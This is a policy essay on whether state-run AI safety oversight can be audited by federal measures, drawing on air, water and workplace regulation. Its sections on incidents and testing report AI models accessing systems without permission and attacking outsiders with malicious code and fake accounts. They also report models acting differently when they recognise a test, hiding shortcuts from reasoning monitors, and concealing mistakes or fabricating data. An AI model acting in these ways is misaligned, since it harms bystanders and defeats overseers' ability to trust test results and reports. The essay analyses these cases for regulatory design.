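The Clean Air Act is closer to the New Federalism model than workplace safety regulation is, because it starts from an outcome. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, including ozone, lead and fine particles, and the states decide how to meet those limits.

For ozone, the main ingredient of smog, the limit is 70 parts per billion. At each monitoring station, officials find the highest eight-hour average for every day of the year, take the fourth-highest of these daily figures, and average the yearly results over three years. If the result at any station in an area is above the limit, the area fails. Using the fourth-highest day and three years of data keeps one unusual hot spell from causing an area to fail.

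Each state must then submit a state implementation plan. The state can require filters on power plants, test car exhausts, restrict solvents in paint or choose some other mix of measures, as long as it can show that they will bring the air within the limit on time. States show this partly with computer models of how pollution forms and travels. Once EPA approves the plan, federal officials, like the state, can enforce its rules against companies.

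If a state does not submit an adequate plan or fails to carry it out, penalties follow a timetable:

- After 18 months, a company that wants to build or expand a large source of pollution in the affected area must remove two tons of existing emissions for every ton it adds.
- Six months later, the state loses federal money for many highway projects in the area.
- Where a state's plan is missing or EPA has rejected it, EPA must write a federal plan within two years of that finding, unless the state fixes the problem first.

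EPA can impose the early penalties without having to run anything itself. They make it harder for companies to expand and for officials to build roads, and both groups can press the state to cooperate. This makes the threat more credible than OSHA's, although EPA has seldom had to impose the highway penalty.

A federal plan creates work for EPA, but the plan can be limited to what the state has refused to do. In 2010 Texas refused to issue permits covering greenhouse gases from large new plants. EPA took over those permits and left Texas in charge of its other air permits. Companies disliked dealing with two agencies and complained of delays, and in 2013 the Texas legislature authorised the state to issue the greenhouse gas permits. EPA handed them back in 2014. The federal government did not need to punish Texas, because the companies themselves wanted the state to take over.

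The law treats a state differently if it has a good plan but still misses the limit. An area that misses its ozone deadline usually moves into a more serious category, which gives it more time but requires stricter controls. The state therefore has less freedom over how it meets the limit, but it does not automatically lose money. This is sensible when a state can do everything asked of it and still fail because of the weather or pollution from elsewhere.

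National emissions of the six pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020, by EPA's count. State plans did not cause all of this decline, since EPA itself regulates exhaust from new cars and federal rules apply directly to many industrial plants. But federal officials can at least use the monitors to see whether the air is getting cleaner. No comparable measure existed for most TANF spending or for the quality of a state's safety inspections.

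State and local agencies run most of the monitors, so the measurement is not wholly independent of the states. Federal rules make it hard to manipulate by specifying the equipment, where it can stand and how staff must calibrate it. The readings are also public, so anyone with a good instrument or satellite data can check them. Many particle monitors took a sample only every sixth day, on a schedule that EPA published in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. It also found that local governments were more likely to issue pollution warnings on days when the monitors were on. States can also ask EPA to ignore readings from wildfires and other exceptional events, and these requests are often fair but sometimes debatable.

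### Flint

Drinking water has a federal limit too, but in Flint, Michigan, the state had far more control over the information. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, a state that adopts rules at least as strict as EPA's can become their main enforcer, a role called primacy. Every state except Wyoming has primacy. Water suppliers, many of them city governments, test their own water and report to the state, which reports to EPA.

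In April 2014 Flint, then under a state-appointed manager, began drawing water from the Flint River to save money. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality did not require the city to add chemicals that stop water from corroding pipes. Lead from old pipes got into the water. By February 2015 a test at one home had found 104 parts per billion of lead, when the federal action level was 15.

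EPA's regional office asked the state what treatment Flint was using. State officials first replied that the city had a corrosion control programme, then admitted in April that it had none. In June an EPA specialist, Miguel Del Toral, wrote a memo warning of a serious danger. Under federal rules, a city must act if more than a tenth of its samples contain over 15 parts per billion of lead. That summer, state officials had Flint drop two high readings from its results, which lowered the official figure to 11.

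People outside the regulatory agencies exposed the lead contamination in Flint's water. Researchers from Virginia Tech tested water in hundreds of homes, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had about doubled. Flint stopped using the river in October 2015, and EPA issued an emergency order in January 2016.

EPA's inspector general later concluded that the agency had enough information and authority to issue that order in June 2015, seven months before it did. The regional office had believed it could not act because the state was already taking steps. Michigan kept its primacy, and withdrawing it during the crisis probably would not have helped, since EPA would have had to take over the oversight of every public water system in the state to deal with one. EPA needed a quicker and narrower power, which it already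 had but hesitated to use against a state that was supposed to be in charge.

Air monitors would have revealed an equivalent failure sooner, because they measure outdoor air that everyone shares. Lead levels in tap water differ between houses, so the result depends on which taps a city tests, how residents take the samples and which samples officials count. Federal officials who depend on a regulator for information will probably be slow to discover that the regulator has failed.

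### Pollution that leaves the state

The lead in Flint's water poisoned people in Michigan, where voters could punish the officials responsible. But much pollution crosses state borders, and a state has less reason to control it because the benefits of doing so go to people elsewhere.

The economist Hilary Sigman measured this effect in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005). Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA issues permits to factories and sewage works that discharge into rivers, but it can authorise a state to issue them instead. States received this authority at different times. Sigman compared water quality at river monitoring stations, controlling for permanent differences between locations, and found that it was about 4 per cent worse downstream of states that had the authority. She estimated that this cost people downstream $17 million a year.

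That effect is modest, and it does not show that states are bad at controlling pollution in general. Sigman's later study of rivers around the world compared a pollutant whose effects stay local with one that travels farther downstream. In the estimates that allowed for fixed differences between places, more decentralised government was associated with higher levels of only the pollutant that travels farther. If decentralised governments were simply less competent or less strict, levels of both pollutants should have been higher.

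This also explains why Sigman's results look worse for the states than Morantz's and Bradbury's do. A builder who falls from a roof in Oregon is usually an Oregon resident with a family, colleagues and perhaps a union there, so the state bears most of the harm from lax inspection and gets most of the benefit of good inspection. A state that lets a factory pollute a river near its border keeps the jobs and taxes while the dirty water flows to its neighbour. An advanced AI model is more like the factory, because much of the harm it causes can fall outside the state that regulates it.

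The Clean Air Act tries to deal with this by requiring each state's plan to stop pollution that contributes significantly to another state's failure to meet the limits. Enforcing the requirement has been difficult, even though the programme has good monitors and decades of experience. In 2023 EPA rejected many states' plans for controlling ozone that drifts downwind, and issued a federal plan covering 23 states. Several states and companies sued, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court put the plan on hold while the case continued.

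### A weaker federal overseer

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has reduced the capacity of both agencies. In July 2025, EPA announced that it would close its research office and that its workforce would fall to about 12,400, from about 16,200 in January. With nearly a quarter fewer staff, the agency will find it harder to check state plans, and harder still to write and run a federal replacement.

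Cohn and Mast report that the administration tried to close OSHA field offices and issued guidance that lets staff cut some penalties by up to 70 per cent. It also tried to eliminate the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the research agency that helped to pay for Gray and Mendeloff's study of consultations. Good Jobs First, which campaigns for corporate accountability, found that federal enforcement of wage and safety rules fell significantly during the administration's first year (reported in Khafagy 2026, *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again, Report Finds*).

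States with their own plans can partly make up for this, because their inspectors do not work for OSHA. Some other states are also trying to protect themselves. If Washington eliminates existing federal standards, an Illinois law directs the state's agencies to keep state standards at least as protective as those were.

But the "at least as effective" test compares a state with the federal programme, so the minimum falls when federal enforcement weakens. A state that halved its fines would look no worse beside OSHA if OSHA had halved its own. By contrast, the ozone limit stays at 70 parts per billion however many people EPA employs, and EPA can change it only by going through a public process and defending the decision in court.

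State officials also worry about a rule that OSHA proposed in 2025. Where no specific standard exists, inspectors rely on employers' general duty to protect workers from known hazards. The rule would exempt hazards that are "inherent and inseparable from the core nature" of a job, and OSHA expects this to affect only about 500 employers in sport and entertainment. Bloomberg Government's *OSHA Plan Saps Enforcement Power for Dangerous Jobs, States Warn* (2025) reported that the association of state plans fears OSHA could later compel states to adopt the weaker version. The proposal did not require states to change their programmes, but OSHA asked for comments on this point.

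Kentucky has less protection than most because in March 2025 its legislature barred the state's plan from enforcing standards stricter than the federal ones. A weaker federal duty would therefore weaken the state's too. Kimberlee Perry, who runs the state's Department of Workplace Standards, told OSHA that the change would leave Kentucky's horse-racing and bourbon industries partly unregulated.

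## What outcomes of AI safety could a federal auditor measure?

The ozone limit works as a federal standard because regulators can measure ozone the same way whatever rules a state has written, and outsiders can check the results. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a federal auditor would have to judge it by catastrophes, critical safety incidents, near misses (events that could have done serious harm but did not), the results of tests on models, or companies' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

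*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, explains when a government can regulate by results. If companies are much alike, the government can tell them which equipment to use. If officials can measure the result, it can set a required result and let companies choose the method, which is known as performance-based regulation. Where companies differ and the result is hard to measure, the best remaining option is often what Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation, in which each company must study its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. For example, inspectors cannot test every sausage, so a meat plant must work out where contamination could get in, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records to show that staff met them.

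AI developers fit that last description well, and laws that require safety frameworks are management-based. But New Federalism is a kind of performance-based regulation of the states, so it needs a result that federal officials can measure. Without one, those officials will end up checking the states' procedures, as OSHA mostly does.

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
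|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | The harm that the law is meant to prevent | The public sees the harm, but the developer holds the records linking it to a model | The count is almost always zero |
| Critical safety incidents | Serious failures | Mostly the developer | The developer may find them late, or the law may define them narrowly |
| Near misses | Failures that could have been serious | Mostly the developer | Whoever searches harder finds more |
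| Model test results | What a model can do, and how it acts in a staged situation | The tester, with whatever access the developer allows | The model may act differently outside the test |
| Compliance with a safety framework | Whether the developer kept its own promises | The developer | The developer may have promised very little |

### Catastrophes

A count of catastrophes would come closest to measuring what the public cares about. Although a developer could hardly hide 50 deaths, it might be able to hide its model's part in them. If someone released a dangerous virus, investigators would need the developer's records to learn whether a model had helped to make it.

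The bigger problem is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose a state oversees five developers for three years, and none of them causes a catastrophe. If each developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record over these 15 developer-years is (1 − *p*)^15, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 18 per cent. So the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that each developer's annual risk is below about 18 per cent.

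To show that the risk is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 clean developer-years, the number *n* at which 0.99^*n* falls to 0.05. With five developers, that would take about 60 years. If the public would accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 risk, it would take about 6,000 years.

A federal official deciding on penalties would also be comparing states. If two states had five developers each, and each developer's yearly risk of catastrophe was 1 per cent in the careful state and 10 per cent in the careless one, the careless state would still have a 21 per cent chance of passing with a clean record over three years. The careful state would have a 14 per cent chance of failing through bad luck.

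These figures understate the auditor's difficulty because they assume that the risk stays the same from year to year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years. A developer's first year without incidents would then be little evidence that the models it was selling in the third year were safe. Developers' risks are also correlated, because they use similar methods and sometimes the same contractors.

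### One model in fifty states

Suppose a company in California trains a model in a Texas data centre, someone in Ohio uses it to attack hospital computers, and patients die in Florida. The auditor could attribute the deaths to any of the four states. If the auditor chose the state where victims live, the measure would partly reflect each state's population. If it chose the state where the developer has its headquarters, California would get most of the blame, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there.

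Comparing states would not show whether one state's rules had worked, because developers usually release the same model across the country. If California passed a rule that halved the risk from a model, the risk would also halve in Nevada and Maine. An auditor would see the same improvement in all three states and might conclude that California's rule had no effect. The comparison would miss a harmful rule for the same reason.

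Researchers could study the older programmes, as Sigman did with river pollution, because different states had different policies. With AI, the auditor could compare harm before and after a new rule, but developers replace their models every few months, so any change in harm might be due to a new model.

Rules about how people use AI within a state are easier to judge. If one state requires a doctor to approve any prescription that an AI agent changes and its neighbour does not, an auditor could compare medication errors in the two states. The New Federalism model would be reasonable for such rules, but it would not help much with the risks that safety frameworks are supposed to control, which come mainly from how a developer trains, tests and guards a model before anyone in any state uses it.

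### Incidents and near misses

Serious incidents are more common than catastrophes, so the auditor would have more to count. But often only the developer can notice them, and it may not notice quickly.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. The timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) shows two delays. OpenAI did not discover the breach until mid-August, when it was reviewing old activity because of another incident. It then took nearly four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. (The government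 was slow as well, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.)

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The state's definition of such an incident covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so a breach like the Medicare one would probably not have counted.

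OpenAI has since started to publish such cases voluntarily. On 16 September it released six, all from training or evaluation, under a new disclosure framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. They included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

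An auditor who ranked developers by published incidents would put OpenAI near the bottom. That ranking might be right, but a developer that published no incidents might have had as many and not looked for them.

Anthropic's count of incidents depended on which transcripts it searched. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models at work and reported three incidents in which a model had got into other organisations' real systems without permission. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude's review found the same four incidents and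 nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's total rose by a third in about six weeks, although no model had behaved any worse in that time. The missing incident came to light partly because an outside organisation was about to look at the records. This is a good argument for outside auditors and a reason not to trust the totals of companies without them.

Differences in detection rates could easily reverse a ranking of states by near misses. Suppose developers in one state have 20 near misses in a year, and the state detects 90 per cent of them and records 18. Developers in another state have 40, but that state detects only 30 per cent and records 12. The second state has twice as many near misses but reports a third fewer. If its grant depended on a low count, it would have a good reason to inspect less.

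Federal auditors could correct for this by running their own search, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and fishing again. Suppose the auditors search the second state's developers and find 10 near misses, 3 of which the state had already found. The state's search seems to catch about 30 per cent of near misses, so the 12 it found suggest a true total of about 40. This works only if the two searches are independent. If both miss the same well-hidden cases, the estimate will be too low. An estimate based on three overlapping cases is also very rough, and the auditors would need access to the developers' raw records to make it.

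Even a complete count of near misses might not measure the risk of a major accident. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. The rig exploded that night and killed 11 people. The crew's record was real, but falls and crushed fingers have different causes from an oil well blowout. Nobody yet knows which small failures of AI models, if any, tend to come before large ones.

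### Testing what models can do

The auditor can use tests to assess models before something goes wrong. A federal body such as CAISI could give every developer's models the same tasks, much as NAEP gave children in every state the same questions. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and others measure conduct, such as whether a model breaks into a computer without permission.

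Capability tests have become expensive and imprecise. METR's time horizons are based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, so longer tasks require more human time. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. METR has measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025, so 32-hour tasks would not stay difficult for long.

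*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every set of assumptions tested. The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 20 hours could have a true time horizon anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. METR's chart is therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model is over or under a legal limit.

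Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that models moved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmarks may also not resemble real work. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models could do reliably inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's figure. Others may read the gap differently, but an auditor would have to decide which number to use.

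Tasks without a checkable answer are the hardest to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This matters for safety because many of the abilities that worry people, such as original research or planning around human opposition, involve judgement.

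A more basic objection to judging states by capability scores is that the scores don't measure how well a state regulates. A model that can find flaws in software is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but it is also more useful, and its developer may have excellent safeguards. An auditor could infer from a rising score that a state had more to regulate, but not that it was regulating badly.

### Testing how models behave

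Conduct tests come closer to what the auditor wants to know. A recent one grew out of a capability test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. During an exercise with internet access, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but no harm resulted (AISI, 2026). The model took unauthorised actions affecting outsiders in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

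In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a conduct test of 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through it. The researchers gave each model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, then recorded how often it attacked someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
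|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A state that oversaw Anthropic would have an incentive to report that the rate of misconduct in tests fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Mythos 5 mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often. If a model holds back because it has recognised a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave outside tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts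 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may look more dangerous in this test than it is. In 89 per cent of runs, it wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that its tools' results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because of that. The same test could therefore understate the danger of one model and overstate that of another.

An auditor could not reliably learn how a model would act by asking it whether an action is harmful. Researchers added increasing amounts of evidence to Mythos 5's notes that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With enough evidence, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would cause real harm. It still attacked in every run they observed until they added an explicit instruction not to, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

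For now, testers can read what a model writes as it works and look for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI researchers found that their models reasoned more about how people were assessing or overseeing them as training went on, and warned that this may not stay visible in the models' written reasoning. If it stops being visible, testers would lose one of their few ways of knowing which scores to doubt.

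Volkswagen exploited this weakness by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2015 the EPA accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust as they were driven on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine how a model behaves in ordinary use, but the records of that use belong to the developer and its customers.

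Developers can also limit what testers see and publish. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), although AISI included the model in its October comparison. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). That concern is fair, but a federal agency would find it hard to defend penalizing a state based on evidence the state could not see.

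### What happens when the score matters

So far the measures are imperfect, but nobody has tried very hard to game them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed what happens when people do in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a worker does two jobs and the employer can measure only one. If pay is fixed and the worker doesn't mind doing a reasonable amount of work, the worker may as well divide the time as the employer asks. If the employer then adds a bonus for the measured job, every hour spent on the other job costs the worker money, so the worker shifts effort to the measured one.

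In a simple model of a worker with two jobs, an hour on either is equally tiring, and the employer needs both done. The best contract then has no bonus, even though the employer can measure one of the jobs perfectly. An AI safety office also has work that is easy to measure, such as processing incident reports, and work that is harder to measure, such as noticing that a developer's explanation makes no sense. If a grant depended on the easily measured work, the office would probably do less of the other kind.

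Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, describes a similar result from a small experimental training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

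An auditor who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google tested the penalty in one small run and inferred the extra shortcuts from features of the solutions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Still, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google takes the risk seriously enough that it does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

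A developer whose state had money at stake would face the same pressure. If regulators rewarded low attack rates in AISI's simulated exercises, developers could train models on similar exercises until the rates fell. The models might become safer in general, or better at recognising that kind of exercise, and regulators could not tell which from the score alone.

### Compliance with a safety framework

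Auditors could check whether developers do what their safety frameworks promise. For example, they could confirm that a company ran the promised tests before releasing a model, and that the responsible executive saw the results and signed the decision. Records of these steps usually exist and are available soon afterward, and a developer that forges them takes a serious legal risk. This is the most practical measure in the list, though GAO would class it as a measure of process rather than outcome.

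The obvious weakness of this measure is that developers write the promises they are audited against. A company that promises to retest its models every month will fail the audit if it is sometimes late, while one that promises to retest "as appropriate" will pass. Developers can also leave out important subjects. Cheng noted that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. A government can address this by specifying what a framework must contain, but it then begins to choose the means of achieving safety.

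Coglianese and Lazer also noted that a company may care less about safety than the public does, and can then treat planning as paperwork. Inspectors therefore have to tell a serious plan from one that is only well written, which takes more expertise than checking that a plan exists.

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) helps explain why agencies often settle for the easier check. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. An army in peacetime can watch its soldiers train but cannot find out whether the training would win a war. Wilson called such agencies procedural organisations. Their managers can see only the work, so they tend to control it through detailed rules, and following the rules can become more important than achieving results.

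A state AI office would be in much the same position as that army, and its federal auditor would be even further removed. The auditor could count the state's inspections but would have little idea whether they made a dangerous release less likely.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators manage

The best reply to all these problems is probably that regulators in aviation and nuclear power still learn a good deal, even though those industries also have rare disasters and self-interested companies.

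In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could use a similar system, but there are few foreign examples to copy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found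 reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed.

NASA warns against using the safety reports pilots send it to work out how often a problem occurs, because pilots choose whether to send them. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The system works partly because no one loses money or a licence over the number of reports. If Congress made near misses part of a state's score, developers and states would have a reason to stop reporting them, and Congress would lose the information those reports provide.

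Nuclear regulators use near misses to estimate risk, so they can learn about the risk of a meltdown without waiting for one to happen. After an unusual event at an American reactor, such as the failure of a backup pump, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate the chance that the event would have led to reactor core damage. It classes the event as a precursor to an accident if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

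The calculation is possible because engineers know what a reactor's safety systems are, how they depend on each other and roughly how often each one fails. No one has a comparable understanding of how a model that creates fake accounts today might contribute to a catastrophe next year. An AI regulator could still classify near misses by severity, as OpenAI does with its own, but it would be relying on judgement rather than a calculation like the nuclear commission's.

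Good numbers can also be misleading. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stationed inspectors at the plant and rated its performance well. GAO concluded in 2004 that the inspections and ratings had given the commission inaccurate and incomplete information.

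For AI, the most promising approach is probably to use tests and process audits to check each other. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model and sent the company an "assurance checklist". The company's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. This review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

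Bad results are also easier to trust than good ones. A model that behaves well may have recognised the test, but one that attacks an outsider has at least shown that it can and sometimes will. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take such behaviour seriously even when the model has written that the situation is simulated. A federal auditor could treat a failed test, or a sudden fall in reported near misses, as a reason to inspect the developer's records, though cutting the state's grant would not give the auditor access to them.

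## Are states well placed to choose the safety rules for AI developers?

Three states have already used the kind of freedom that New Federalism would give them. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. No federal law set the content of these laws, so they are the best evidence of what states do when they can choose.

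### What the three laws require

California, New York and Illinois chose nearly the same rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a "core regulatory template" common to all three, and much of the wording is identical. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with a finding that California "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and the final RAISE bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), opens with the same finding about New York.

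All three laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must write a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they protect it from theft, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. The laws do not set a maximum level of risk or specify a test that a model must pass. Although the states could have chosen how to achieve safety, they left most of that choice to the developers.

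Illinois departs furthest from the template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. But state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
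|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after there is reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after there is reason to believe it happened |
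| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
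| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (registration) and January 2028 (frameworks and audits) |

The definition of an incident, which is the same in all three states, matters more than whether the reporting deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. None of the three would probably have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because it injured nobody.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, although a company could face several at once. The main penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking them.

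### Staffing and enforcement so far

California assigned the work of carrying out SB 53 to existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services, better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of developers' internal risk assessments. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. SB 53 does not require any of them to hire AI specialists, and it does not charge developers a fee to fund this work.

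New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of running their programmes. These fees weaken the case for a block grant, because a state that can bill developers has less to lose if the federal government withdraws its money. The office running New York's programme can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, without returning to the legislature. No state's law sets a minimum number of staff, so the quality of oversight will depend heavily on whom the agencies can hire.

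Only California has much of an enforcement record. In August 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The same week, he said his office was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, Roger Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026).

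California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim for conduct that harms a whole community, and attorneys general used it long before SB 53. The case therefore shows that a state is willing to sue a leading developer, but it is weaker evidence that SB 53 works.

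The public will learn a little more when the Office of Emergency Services starts publishing a yearly summary of incidents in January 2027. The summaries will be anonymized, and the reports behind them are exempt from California's public records law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out its AI safety law will affect AI governance far outside the state.

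### When a federal standard can replace the state's

SB 53 allows a federal standard to take the place of California's own rules on reporting incidents. It works in stages:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must deal with catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require reports to California.
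2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard.
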